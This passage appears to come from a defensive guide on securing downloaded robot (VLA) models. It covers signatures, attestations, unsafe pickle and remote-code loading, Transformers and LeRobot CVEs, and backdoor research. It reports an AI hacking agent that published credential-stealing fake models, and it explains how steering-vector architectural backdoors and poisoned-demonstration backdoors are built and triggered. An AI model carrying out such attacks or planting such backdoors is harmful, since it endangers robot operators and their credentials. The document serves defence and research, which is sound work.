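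Users can also weaken the check themselves. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the verification tool has an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. This option is convenient when the folder contains harmless notes, but verification would also pass if someone had added a Python file.

### Who signs robot models today

NVIDIA has signed all models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but describes the feature as experimental.

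Robot builders have benefited little from model signing so far. NVIDIA signs its models in NGC, but its Hugging Face repository for GR00T N1.6 contained no signature file in April 2026. OpenVLA's repository had none in October 2025.

Even when a model is signed, few downloads check the signature automatically. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's model-serving software compares checksums automatically, but users have to verify the signature separately by finding the right version, downloading the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and running a command. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a 2026 study of how servers load models, found more generally that publishers do sign models but enforcement at download is still manual.

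Hugging Face offers a different kind of signature, on individual commits. These signatures exist because git, the version-control system the hub uses, lets people put any author's name on their changes. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user submitting a change as Elon Musk. A commit gets a "Verified" badge if its signature matches a public key the user has uploaded to their Hugging Face account.

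The badge confirms the origin of a commit, not the account's connection to the OpenVLA team, but it is easy to misread as a mark of the official version. The latest commit in tt1225's personal copy of openvla-7b, which contains edited Python code, correctly has the badge, while the latest commit in the official repository's October 2025 listing does not have one.

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found that only about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits to the Hugging Face repositories they studied from 2023 had signatures, and only 296 of those were valid. Hugging Face did not publish users' public keys and declined to share them with the researchers, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own verification. On Maven Central, a site for Java software that requires signatures, publishers signed 97.1% of files. The researchers concluded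 that a site's policy affected signing far more than news of attacks did. The Hugging Face counts are three years old, and verified commits are easy to find now, but the researchers also identified a weakness that remains in the design. Each signature covers only one set of changes, and a repository can mix signed and unsigned commits, whereas an OMS signature covers all the files the user receives.

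Since June 2026, Hugging Face has also tried to make publishers' accounts harder to hijack. Its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced a way for automated publishing systems to upload models without a stored access token. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the system instead proves its identity and receives a token that lasts an hour and works for one repository. A leaked token is therefore much less useful to a thief, and the upload record refers to the system that made the upload. The Python package site PyPI uses the same approach, and its *Security model* warns that a flaw in the publishing system can be as damaging as stolen credentials.

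Until VLA publishers sign their releases, the builder can sign their own stored copy with the OMS tool. Signing it on the day of the first checks would let them detect any later change on the office server, on the policy server or during transfer to the robot.

### A valid signature on a bad model

Verifying a checkpoint's signature confirms who signed it and that the files haven't changed since, but it doesn't test how the model behaves. A laboratory might train a policy on shared recordings without knowing that one contributor staged some of them so that the arm drops whatever it is holding when a blue mug is in view. If the laboratory signs the finished checkpoint and a builder downloads it, verification succeeds because the files match the manifest and the signer is the right one, but the arm still drops things near blue mugs. If a disk error changes one byte of the weights in another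 builder's copy of a clean, signed checkpoint, verification fails, although the robot would probably behave exactly as before.

A signature is evidence of who vouched for the files and whether they have changed since. Google says its guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the infrastructure on which the publisher trained the model. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, treats signatures mainly as a way to hold people to their claims. In its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), users decide whether they trust an author before they check the signature, and they can withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. This is useful after an incident, but it doesn't protect the first robot affected.

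When someone converts a model to a compressed format, the signature on the original files doesn't cover the new copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that only proves who made it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether outsiders could check such copies by repeating the conversion. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of language models in the GGUF format. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, which may be needed to reproduce a copy exactly.

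They then tried to reproduce the compressed files of four models whose publishers had disclosed most of the other inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files. They then worked out two missing details: a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic and, for some models, the precision used for each block of weights. With these, seven of eight files matched exactly on x86 processors, the type in most PCs. One compiler setting also gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, so publishers could solve much of the problem by adopting it and recording how they made each file.

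If a repeated conversion doesn't exactly match the published one, it is hard to tell tampering from harmless differences between computers. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could make the smallest possible change to about 0.2% of the weights without standing out, and their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit. Repeating the conversion also can't reveal a backdoor in the original model, because an honest conversion will carry it over. A robot builder who needs a smaller model is better off converting the official files themselves than checking a stranger's conversion.

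Fine-tuning has a similar effect. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation of a model requires new digests and a new signature. After full fine-tuning, the publisher's signature no longer matches the builder's weights. If the builder instead uses low-rank adaptation and stores the added matrices separately, the original signature stays valid for the downloaded files, and only the matrices need a new signature.

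### Records of how a model was made

A builder who wants to know more about a model than who published it needs records of its training. Security engineers call a signed statement about a file an attestation. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal for the OMS project, ralphbean distinguishes an ordinary model signature from two other records. A build attestation in the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) format describes how the model was produced. An AI bill of materials lists its components, including training datasets, earlier models and software.

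A build attestation for a policy fine-tuned from OpenVLA might record the version of the training script, the cloud service that ran it, and the digests of the input dataset and the resulting checkpoint. Anyone who knew the correct dataset digest could then detect a swapped dataset. The 2025 description of *Sentry*, a system for authenticating machine-learning files, similarly covers signatures for both datasets and models. But correctly identifying a dataset does not show that its recordings are trustworthy. Users also have to trust the machine that issued the attestation, because outsiders can rarely repeat a large training run and get identical weights.

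The bill of materials for the same policy would list OpenVLA, SigLIP, DINOv2, Llama 2, the robot datasets and the software libraries. If someone later discovers that a component is malicious, builders can check the list to see whether their robot depends on that component, though the list doesn't prevent attacks by itself.

Standards for these records are still incomplete. Liu and Tsai discuss CycloneDX ML-BOM, a format for listing a model's components, and a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft would record digests for the original weights, the compressed copy and the conversion tool, along with an acceptable error for each layer, but a small, targeted edit could stay within that error. None of the specifications they examined requires a record of the calibration data that guides some conversions, so a dishonest converter could choose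 that data without the record showing it.

In practice, many robot builders have to rely on the model card. The card for *gr00t n1.7 so101 molmoact2*, a fine-tuned version of GR00T, lists the exact commit of the training code, the versions of the main libraries, the type of graphics card and a running time of about 11.5 hours. The card for another fine-tuned version, robocurve's *GR00T N1.7*, lists the code commit and library versions as unknown and discloses that the team reconstructed the card from leftover files. These disclosures let a builder see that nobody could repeat the training from that record. The first card gives a builder far more to check, but the uploader wrote it, and anyone could write an equally detailed card for a tampered model.

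Researchers have also looked for ways to test a model's ancestry without relying on its publisher's records. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses how to test whether one language model derives from another. Such a test could expose an uploader who falsely claims that a model descends from a well-known one. Unlike a comparison of digests, the test is statistical, so it can miss a real descendant or wrongly identify an unrelated model as one. Error rates measured on language models might not apply to robot policies, which produce movements instead of text.

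Even a perfect lineage test would be a poor defence against backdoors. If an attacker fine-tunes OpenVLA on poisoned recordings, the resulting model is still a descendant of OpenVLA, and the test should confirm that. The test is more useful when builders already know that a model is malicious and want to find its unlabelled descendants.

The table matches each check to the places where tampering can enter, assuming the builder applies the check to every file and, where possible, to the backbone and datasets.

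| Check | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' link and account name | Lookalike names; unofficial copies | A hijacked account; a break-in at the hub; a poisoned backbone or dataset |
| Full commit hash | Later updates; a new owner of an old account name | Anything already wrong with that revision; false files from an intruder at the hub |
| Recorded digests and a stored copy | Any change after the first download, including one made inside the hub | Anything wrong with the first download |
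| "Verified" badge on a commit | Changes under a false author's name | Lookalike accounts with their own keys; unsigned commits in the same repository |
| Publisher's signature on the whole release | Altered copies; uploads with a stolen hub password; changes made inside the hub | A stolen signing identity; a poisoned backbone or dataset; other people's conversions |
| Exact repetition of a conversion | Changes made during the conversion | A backdoor in the original weights |
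| Build attestation | A swapped dataset, script or starting model, if the builder knows the right digests | Poisoned recordings in the expected dataset; a compromised training machine |
| AI bill of materials | Continued use of a component after someone has exposed it | Malicious components that nobody has discovered or listed |
| Lineage test | False claims about a model's ancestry, with some errors | A backdoor in a genuine descendant |

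## Opening the files without running an attacker's code

Downloading a model only copies files to a disk. The risk to the computer begins when a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers loads those files, which involves reading the settings, building the network, filling in the weights and preparing the processor for images and text. Code from a malicious repository can run at several of these steps with the user's permissions. It could read the user's passwords, alter other checkpoints on the disk and, on a robot's computer, send commands to the motors.

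### Pickle and safetensors

Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. For a block of weights, the instructions might be to create a grid of a certain size and fill it with the numbers that follow. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the format lets a file call functions and doesn't restrict which ones. An attacker can choose one that starts an operating-system command. The command runs while the file is opening, before the program can check whether the file contains a model. The security company SecureLayer7 describes Python's pickle loader as an interpreter for a small programming language, and quotes the warning in Python's documentation: "Only unpickle data you trust."

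PyTorch, which most open VLA models run on, long saved weights as pickles, usually in files ending in .bin, .pt or .pth. Since version 2.6, its loading function has by default let pickles call only the few functions needed to rebuild weights. Hugging Face's LeRobot 0.6.0 supports PyTorch 2.7 to 2.11, so its users have this protection unless a script sets `weights_only=False`. An old checkpoint may not load without that setting, which gives people a reason to turn off the protection for the files they should trust least.

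The safetensors format has no instruction for calling a function. A file starts with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, and the rest is the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory. LeRobot and the OpenVLA team save their checkpoints in this format.

Safetensors prevents a weight file from running code on the computer that loads it, but it doesn't prevent the weights from making the robot behave harmfully. If an attacker changes a weight from 0.013 to 0.019, the file is still valid, and enough well-chosen changes like this create a backdoor. The format also doesn't secure the other files in the repository, such as OpenVLA's three Python files.

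### Python files in the repository

Transformers has built-in code for many kinds of network. Developers of a new design often publish their own code beside the weights, so that people can use the model before Hugging Face adds it to the library. Loading such a model works as follows:

1. The library reads config.json and finds the Python files and classes listed under auto_map.
2. It checks whether the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. If not, it should refuse to run the file.
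3. It downloads the Python file and imports it. Importing runs every statement at the top level of the file, even if the program never uses the class it was looking for.
4. It builds the network from the class and reads the weights.

An attacker's code therefore runs before the library loads the weights, whatever their format. OpenVLA's loading script twice gives permission to run the repository's code, once for the processor and once for the model, so a builder has two sets of code to review.

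Some builders can avoid this risk by using a model whose code comes with the library. For example, Hugging Face has ported MolmoAct2 into LeRobot, so a MolmoAct2 checkpoint in LeRobot's format doesn't have to supply its own network code. LeRobot is also third-party code, but everyone who installs a given release gets the same code, and far more people read it than the Python files in a personal copy of a model.

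In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an attacker using the auto_map route to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's account of JFrog's report attributes the attack to ARTEX, an AI hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. On November 24 the agent's account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned as a fine-tuned language model, but it contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights.

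The agent had given the program several ways to start. The configuration file directed the library to malicious Python files, and two pickle files contained the same code. The chat template was written to escape the restricted environment where Transformers runs templates. Current PyTorch blocks the pickles by default and Transformers blocks the template, but some model servers process templates without those restrictions. Neither protection helps a user who has allowed the Python files to run.

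Once running, the program collected environment variables, the settings a computer passes to its programs, which often include passwords and access tokens. It also looked for credentials for Kubernetes, a system for managing many servers. It then uploaded everything to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A firewall would have trouble stopping the upload, because a machine that fine-tunes hub models usually needs to reach the hub.

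Fourteen seconds after uploading the model, the agent tested it on its own machine, and the program published the agent's API key and database password. The agent then created nine malformed repositories to test how the library loads tokenizers. Five hours after its first upload, it uploaded mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weight files, under a new account name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no stolen data from anyone but the agent.

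People responded quickly in this case, which is reassuring, but the attack took little effort. One agent went through two fake models and nine experiments in a day, and it was caught partly because of its own mistake. A robot team's server would have held much of what the agent was looking for, including any hub token the team had passed to a container.

### Simulation environments from the hub

A builder may want to test a downloaded policy in simulation before it moves a real arm. LeRobot's EnvHub feature can fetch a simulated environment from the hub with one line of code. Hugging Face's *Loading Environments from the Hub* explains that the repository must contain a Python file, normally env.py, which LeRobot runs on the user's machine to create the simulation. Testing this way can therefore expose the builder to code from a second stranger, even if the policy is only a safetensors file.

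LeRobot runs env.py only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face advises users to read the file first, pin the commit hash, prefer well-known publishers and run untrusted code in a container or virtual machine. It also advises them to check requirements.txt, which lists the other packages the environment needs. LeRobot doesn't install these automatically, but the environment won't work without them, and each one brings in more code. Pinning the commit hash keeps the list from changing, but if the list doesn't specify package versions, two people can still install different software from it.

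An environment also determines whether the policy has succeeded. A malicious environment could report a high success rate for a bad policy without touching any other file on the computer, and a programming mistake could have the same effect. Builders should watch some of the simulated rollouts instead of relying on the reported success rate.

For standard tests, a builder may not need a stranger's environment. The evaluation command in LeRobot 0.6.0 covers nine benchmark families, including LIBERO, and Hugging Face supplies a container image for each of the six families added in that release.

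### When the safe setting fails

With `trust_remote_code=False`, Transformers is supposed to load a model without running any code from the repository. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that bypassed this protection. An attacker only had to add a particular field to config.json, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). An ordinary loading command then ran the attacker's code without a warning.

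The flaw involved kernels, small programs that speed up calculations on a graphics card. Transformers can download kernels from the hub if the user has installed the `kernels` package. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes the flaw to Transformers failing to filter the configuration file's internal fields and running downloaded kernels without isolation.

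The flaw Pluto found affects versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on machines with the kernels package installed. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, which asks for consent before loading an untrusted kernel. Pluto estimates that people downloaded the affected versions 232 million times in the six months before the fix. Many of those downloads would have gone to machines without the kernels package, so the number of vulnerable computers was smaller, but nobody has published a count.

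The fix was released three months before the disclosure, so anyone who updated routinely was already safe when the flaw became public. Robot teams have good reason to freeze their software, since a new library version can break an old policy, but a team that had done so could have been exposed for months without knowing. A team that can't move to 5.3.0 can at least remove the kernels package and search every config.json for the field `_attn_implementation_internal`, which Pluto treats as a warning sign. The OSV entry doesn't identify the change that introduced the flaw and lists all code before the fix as affected, which is a more cautious position on old versions than Pluto's.

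GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a similar flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loads LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. The user's refusal to run remote code applied to the outer model, but a setting in the downloaded configuration could override it for a model nested inside. Few robot builders want LightGlue, but they may still load it unknowingly, because the library's general-purpose loader picks the type of network from the repository's own configuration file and an attacker could give a LightGlue repository any name.

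Leaving remote code off is still worthwhile because it blocks the method that the ARTEX agent and the fake Qwen2 repositories relied on. But it is one setting in a large program, and researchers found two ways around it within months. Loading an unfamiliar model on a machine with nothing to steal reduces the harm if there is a third.

### An attack through LeRobot's network connection

LeRobot has had a serious pickle flaw that does not involve a malicious download, so even a builder who used only safetensors files from publishers they had checked could have been vulnerable.

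The flaw, CVE-2026-25874, is in the code that connects LeRobot's policy server to the robot's own computer. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends a policy server for slow VLA models such as π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA. Up to version 0.5.1, LeRobot sent messages between the two computers as pickles and unpickled them on arrival, according to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC*. The connection was unencrypted, and neither computer verified the other's identity.

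Anyone who could reach the server over the network could therefore send it a malicious pickle and run commands on it. The robot's computer also opened the server's replies, so an attacker who took over or impersonated the policy server could run commands on the machine connected to the motors. VulnCheck rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Builders who never start the policy server are not exposed to the flaw, and LeRobot's basic installation leaves out the networking package that the server needs.

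A researcher using the name chenpinji had reported the problem in December 2025, according to The Hacker News. LeRobot's maintainers acknowledged it in January and said that this part of the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had mainly been a research tool, so it had not focused strongly on the security of deployed robots. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck, who found the flaw independently, pointed out that Hugging Face had created safetensors because pickle is dangerous. LeRobot's code also contained comments that made an automatic security checker ignore the relevant lines.

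The CVE Program's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) includes an April assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA noted that working demonstration code existed and that attackers could automate the attack, but it recorded no real attacks.

The maintainers planned to fix the flaw in version 0.6.0, which came out on July 7, 2026, but it is unclear whether that release contains the fix. Hugging Face's announcement mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this one. The official record, last updated in June, lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version and the status of all others as unknown. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) was updated on July 16, after the release, and still describes the flaw as affecting versions "through 0.5.1".

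The edit history at NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, shows that VulnCheck added that phrase on April 23, more than two months before 0.6.0 existed, so it can't be evidence of whether 0.6.0 is safe. A builder with version 0.6.0 or 0.7.0 can check their own copy by searching LeRobot's async_inference folder for `pickle.loads`, the function that opens pickled data. If that function still opens messages from the network, the flaw is probably still there.

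LeRobot 0.6.0 dropped support for GR00T N1.5, and Hugging Face's announcement tells people who need that model to keep version 0.5.1, which is definitely affected. These users should either run the policy and the robot on one machine without the policy server, or allow only the robot's computer to reach the server's port.

### What the hub's scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows warnings on repository pages. It uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. HiddenLayer noted in its analysis of the July 2026 break-in that Hugging Face also sends files to VirusTotal, which checks them with many antivirus programs.

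A pickle scanner identifies the functions a file would call and checks them against lists of dangerous or permitted ones. This works well against crude attacks, but an attacker can look for a harmful function that the list-makers overlooked. A stricter list catches more attacks but also flags more harmless files, so users learn to ignore warnings.

Python files are harder to judge automatically because malicious code can look like ordinary code. The ARTEX program read environment variables and uploaded a file to the hub. A legitimate training script does both when it reads the user's access token and publishes the finished checkpoint. The two differ in which variables they read and who owns the repository that receives the file, but a scanner can't easily determine what the user would have agreed to.

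In 2026 scanners missed several of the known malicious repositories, including the fake Qwen2 models and the GGUF files that Malspark found. Hugging Face also showed no warning for ARTEX's mistral-7b-utterance, which had no pickle files for a pickle scanner to examine. These cases don't establish a miss rate, because researchers found some of them by looking for what scanners had overlooked, and nobody knows how many attacks the scanners stopped. But they do show that attackers can get past scanners with little skill. A warning is a good reason to reject a repository, but a clean result is only weak evidence that its Python files are safe and no evidence that its weights are free of a backdoor.

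### Backdoors in the model's code

Some malicious model code only changes the model's calculations, without stealing anything, opening a network connection or writing files. Researchers call this an architectural backdoor because the attacker puts the hidden behaviour in the definition of the network instead of training it into the weights.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built such backdoors for models that process images and text. A network of this kind works in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its internal representation, to the next. The attack adds a small step after one layer *i*:

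φ̃ᵢ(*x*) = φᵢ(*x*) + **s** · *T*(*x*)

Here φᵢ(*x*) is the normal representation of the input *x*. The function *T* returns 1 if the input contains a trigger word or character and 0 otherwise. The steering vector **s** is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the representation towards the attacker's goal. Without the trigger, the added term is zero, so the model's answers are identical to those of a clean model.

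As an invented example, suppose a representation has only two values, (0.2, 0.9), instead of the thousands in a real one, and **s** is (1.5, −0.4). On ordinary inputs, the next layer receives (0.2, 0.9). When the trigger appears, **s** is added, so the next layer receives (1.7, 0.5) and processes it as usual.

To find **s**, the attackers run the clean model on two sets of prompts, one with the idea they want to insert and one without it. They average the representations for each set, take the difference between the averages, and multiply it by a number that sets the strength. If the model also takes images, they pair every prompt with the same neutral image so that the difference comes from the words. The attackers don't need poisoned training data or any knowledge of the victim's data.

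Briglia and colleagues report that the method changed models' answers to questions about pictures, the images that generators produced and the order of search results, while behaviour on ordinary inputs stayed normal. They did not test robot policies, but one of the model families they attacked was Qwen3-VL, on which GR00T N1.7's backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, is built. A policy's action head computes movements from the backbone's representations, so a large enough change to those representations should change what the arm does. It is an open question whether an attacker could choose the new movement this way or could only make the robot fail.

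Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a backdoor, because the trigger can be a character that looks like a normal letter but has a different character code, which nobody would type by accident. The attacker must then get that character into the robot's instruction, which a builder can rule out if the robot takes its instructions from a fixed list. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the Python code, so it would not remove the trigger detector.

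Reading the code gives the best chance of finding the backdoor, but this is difficult. Briglia and colleagues named the module they added to Qwen3-VL Qwen3VLSparseResidual, which sounds like a normal part of a network. Earlier research found that people have trouble spotting architectural backdoors even in simpler models. Comparing the file line by line with a trusted version is much easier than judging the file on its own, because the comparison shows every addition, however innocent it looks. If the original publisher is the attacker, there may be no trusted version.

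If the user runs the library's built-in code for the same network, the attacker's module never loads. This may also expose the attack, because Briglia and colleagues store the steering vector among the weights, and Transformers normally warns the user when a checkpoint contains weights the network has no place for. People often ignore that warning because harmless checkpoints can cause it too.

Some developers also distribute models as exported computation graphs, files that record the network's calculations so that other software can run them without the original Python code. The attacker's extra step can be part of such a graph, so a repository without Python files can still contain an architectural backdoor.

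### A loading procedure

The procedure below assumes the builder has already checked the publisher and chosen a revision. It takes perhaps a day for an unfamiliar model with its own code, and much less for a safetensors checkpoint that LeRobot can load with built-in code. The table covers the files a builder is likely to find.

| File | Risk | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| .safetensors | A backdoor in the weights | Accept the format, then test the policy's behaviour |
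| .bin, .pt, .pth, .ckpt, .pkl | Often a pickle, which can run code on opening | Refuse it if a safetensors version exists |
| .py | Can do anything the user can do; can hide an architectural backdoor | Read it and fix its revision |
| config.json | Can direct the library to other code; can change the scale of movements | Read it in a text editor |
| Chat template | Can change the model's input; can attack a server that runs it without restrictions | Compare it with the original publisher's |
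| requirements.txt | Can bring in malicious packages | Check each name and version |
| Exported graph | Can hide an architectural backdoor | Prefer a version with readable code |

The builder should **inspect the file list** on the hub's website before downloading. The weight files should be there and have a plausible size. Most VLA checkpoints use two bytes per weight, so a model with seven billion weights should take up about 14 GB. This check would have exposed mistral-7b-utterance and the most popular fake Qwen2 model, neither of which contained a network.

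**Downloading without loading.** The loading command in most model cards downloads the files and runs them in one step. Hugging Face's download command only copies them, and it can skip unwanted file types such as .bin. If a model is available only as a pickle, it is safest to choose a different model. A builder who has to use the pickle should open it on the isolated machine described below, with `weights_only=True` and PyTorch 2.6 or later, and save the weights as safetensors.

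The builder should check the configuration file for `auto_map` and `_attn_implementation_internal`. An `auto_map` entry can point to Python files in a different repository. If it does, the builder also has to review those files and pin their revision. The builder can also compare the action statistics with those of the original model at this point.

**Reading the Python files.** OpenVLA's three files total roughly a thousand lines, which one person can read in an afternoon. Code that defines a neural network rarely needs network connections, operating-system commands, environment variables or long stretches of unreadable text, so any of these needs an explanation. So does any line that changes the calculation when the input contains a specific word or number. A builder who can't read Python should ask someone who can, or choose a model with built-in code.

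**The builder should load the model on an isolated machine**, either a spare computer or a virtual machine, with no access tokens, saved passwords, shared folders or connection to a robot. The builder copies the downloaded files and the necessary libraries to it, then disconnects the network before loading the model. A container is more convenient but a weaker barrier, because it shares the core of the host's operating system. This test doesn't require a graphics card. OpenVLA's script will load the model on an ordinary processor, though slowly, if the builder removes the optional flash-attention setting and the instruction to move the model to the GPU.

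With the network off, a legitimate model should load entirely from local files. If loading stops because something is missing, the builder still has a dependency to check, such as the separate backbone that some GR00T checkpoints fetch. New background processes, or new files outside the library's usual folders, are much more alarming.

Code that does nothing suspicious during a test isn't proven harmless. According to ThreatRoundup, the Windows program that Malspark discovered in two GGUF models checked whether it was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment for examining suspicious software. Malicious Python code could do the same and wait for a machine with a network connection. The builder should therefore erase the isolated machine after the test. The builder should also compare the original download's digests and give the fine-tuning computer that download instead of any file the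 isolated machine wrote, except a safetensors file converted from a pickle.

The fine-tuning computer will probably need internet access, but it rarely needs to publish anything while working with a stranger's code. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads, which would have stopped the ARTEX program from delivering what it stole. The builder can publish the finished checkpoint from another machine, so that the computer running the downloaded code never holds a token that can change a repository.

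## What a tampered robot model can be made to do

A checkpoint's weights can contain a backdoor even if the checkpoint comes from the right account, matches every digest and loads without running untrusted code. The harm depends on what the attacker trained the robot to do when the trigger appears. Researchers have built backdoors that make an arm miss its target, freeze, open its gripper, fetch the wrong object or carry out an entire task nobody requested. They tested most of these backdoors in simulation, and some of the most effective ones worked less well on a real arm.

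### How one policy can hold two behaviours

A VLA model needs no special machinery to hide a second behaviour. The same weights already produce different movements for "pick up the cup" and "pick up the bowl", and a backdoor adds one more condition of this kind. Suppose that hundreds of recordings show an arm putting a cup on a plate, and a few recordings with a blue cube on the table show it dropping the cup. Training looks for weights *θ* that keep the total error low:

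L(*θ*) = L_ordinary(*θ*) + L_triggered(*θ*)

The model does best on both terms of the training objective if it works normally in ordinary scenes and drops the cup near the cube. The ordinary recordings never include the cube, so training on them does not stop the model from dropping the cup there.

*BadVLA* (2025), which presented an early backdoor attack on VLA models, compared a model's internal representation of a scene with and without the trigger. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.98 before the tampering, so the trigger made almost no difference, and 0.21 afterwards. The tampering kept the representations of ordinary scenes close to the originals, so the rest of the network could still use them. When the trigger appeared, the rest of the network received signals unlike any it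 had learned to handle, and the arm moved off course.

### Making the robot fail its task

In the *BadVLA* experiments, the attacker controls the weights and the training process, as a model's publisher does. The researchers altered versions of OpenVLA and tested them on the four LIBERO task groups with three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the altered models succeeded in 93.3% to 100% of rollouts, about as many as the untampered ones. With a trigger, success fell to zero in ten of the twelve combinations and to 5% in the other two. The attack success score, which multiplies the effects with and without a trigger, ranged from 91.5% to 100%. The researchers don't state the number of rollouts, but every success rate is a multiple of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 per figure.

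The arm usually started normally, then strayed further from its path until it missed the object. The attacker can choose when the robot fails but not how, so the same backdoor might cause a harmless missed grasp one time and a collision another time.

The attack in *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is also meant to cause task failure, but its trigger is the arm's pose at the start of a task rather than something placed in front of the camera. The attacker has to add poisoned recordings to the fine-tuning data and later set the arm's joints to the chosen pose, as a maintenance technician could. Guo and colleagues tested five models, including SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA, on five real tasks with an SO-101, a low-cost desktop arm. They report an attack success rate of about 90% and no loss of ordinary performance.

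Joint readings don't depend on lighting or camera angle, so the robot's pose should be a more dependable trigger for a backdoor than an object. It also leaves nothing odd in the camera footage. A dishonest technician could also sabotage the robot by loosening a bolt, but a backdoor would make the failures look like the model's own mistakes.

### Making the robot stop

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) used a real SO-101 arm throughout. They fine-tuned SmolVLA on 320 recordings of the arm picking up a Lego brick and placing it on a black square. They then added three poisoned recordings, about 1% of the data, in which the instruction began with "!Imperio" and the arm's target was always the same pose. The attacker only contributes data, but someone also has to get "!Imperio" into the robot's instruction later.

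The resulting policy failed in all 90 rollouts with the trigger word and moved to the fixed pose instead of reaching for the brick. This happened whether the word came at the start, middle or end of the instruction, even though the poisoned recordings had it only at the start. In 30 rollouts without the word, the policy succeeded about half the time, as did a policy trained without the poisoned recordings.

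A single poisoned recording cut success with the trigger word to 6.7%. The odd word also confused the unpoisoned policy, which succeeded in only 27.8% of rollouts with it, so the damage from one recording should be measured from 27.8% rather than from the 50% success rate with ordinary instructions. The result with three recordings is much clearer, because misreading an unfamiliar word would not explain why the arm locks into the attacker's pose.

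Bühler and Schutera tested one word, one task and one kind of robot. Their policy also failed half its ordinary rollouts, partly because they stopped each attempt after 30 seconds and let the brick lie anywhere within the arm's working area. An owner used to that many failures might take a long time to connect some of them with a particular word.

### One wrong action at a chosen moment

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that lets a robot work normally until a moment the attacker chooses, then makes it open its gripper. Other researchers know the attack as TabVLA, the name used in an earlier version of the paper. The attacker only needs to poison the training data. When the team fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 simulated demonstrations, poisoning 0.31% of them (one or two recordings) was enough for the attack to work.

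The trigger was a red dot that software drew in the corner of the camera image once the arm had lifted an object above a set height. Xu, Li and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. Over 200 simulated rollouts per test, the gripper did so 98.67% to 99.83% of the time. Without the dot, the tampered model kept at least 98.5% of the clean model's success rate.

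The reaction time comes from the simulator, which ran 500 control steps a second. A real robot partway through a chunk of actions could take half a second to respond, so an attacker would have less control over exactly where a cup falls than the simulated figure suggests.

The team also tried the word "carefully" as a trigger, which is worrying because people might well say it to a robot carrying something fragile. With so few poisoned recordings, the word worked unreliably, and on tasks outside the poisoned group it succeeded only 0.72% of the time. In the team's results, the dot worked alone and adding the word gave no consistent benefit, although the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes DropVLA as needing an image patch and a word together. Moving the dot to a part of the image where it had never appeared during training greatly weakened the attack.

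### A different goal, or a whole task

An attacker may want the robot to do something useful to them, which a score based on task failure can't measure. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called GoBA and a scale for measuring this. The trigger was a box with a toxic-material label. When the box was on the table, the robot was supposed to ignore its instruction, pick up the box and put it on the right-hand side. The attacker only contributes demonstrations, but a lot of them, with one in ten training recordings poisoned.

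The scale has three levels. The arm touches nothing at the lowest, moves toward the box but fails to grasp it or put it in the right place at the middle, and completes the attacker's goal at the top. On the four LIBERO groups, π0 reached the top level in 97.0% of rollouts on average and OpenVLA in 58.4%. OpenVLA stopped at the middle level in another 33% to 41% of rollouts.

When the box was present, π0 failed the user's task every time and OpenVLA failed it at least 97.5% of the time, so by that measure alone the two models look equally vulnerable. But whether the attack achieves its own goal also depends on how well the model can grasp objects. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues found that objects that were hard to grasp led to more failed attempts and fewer completed goals. Without the box, both tampered models did about as well as their untampered versions, or slightly better, over three runs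 of each evaluation.

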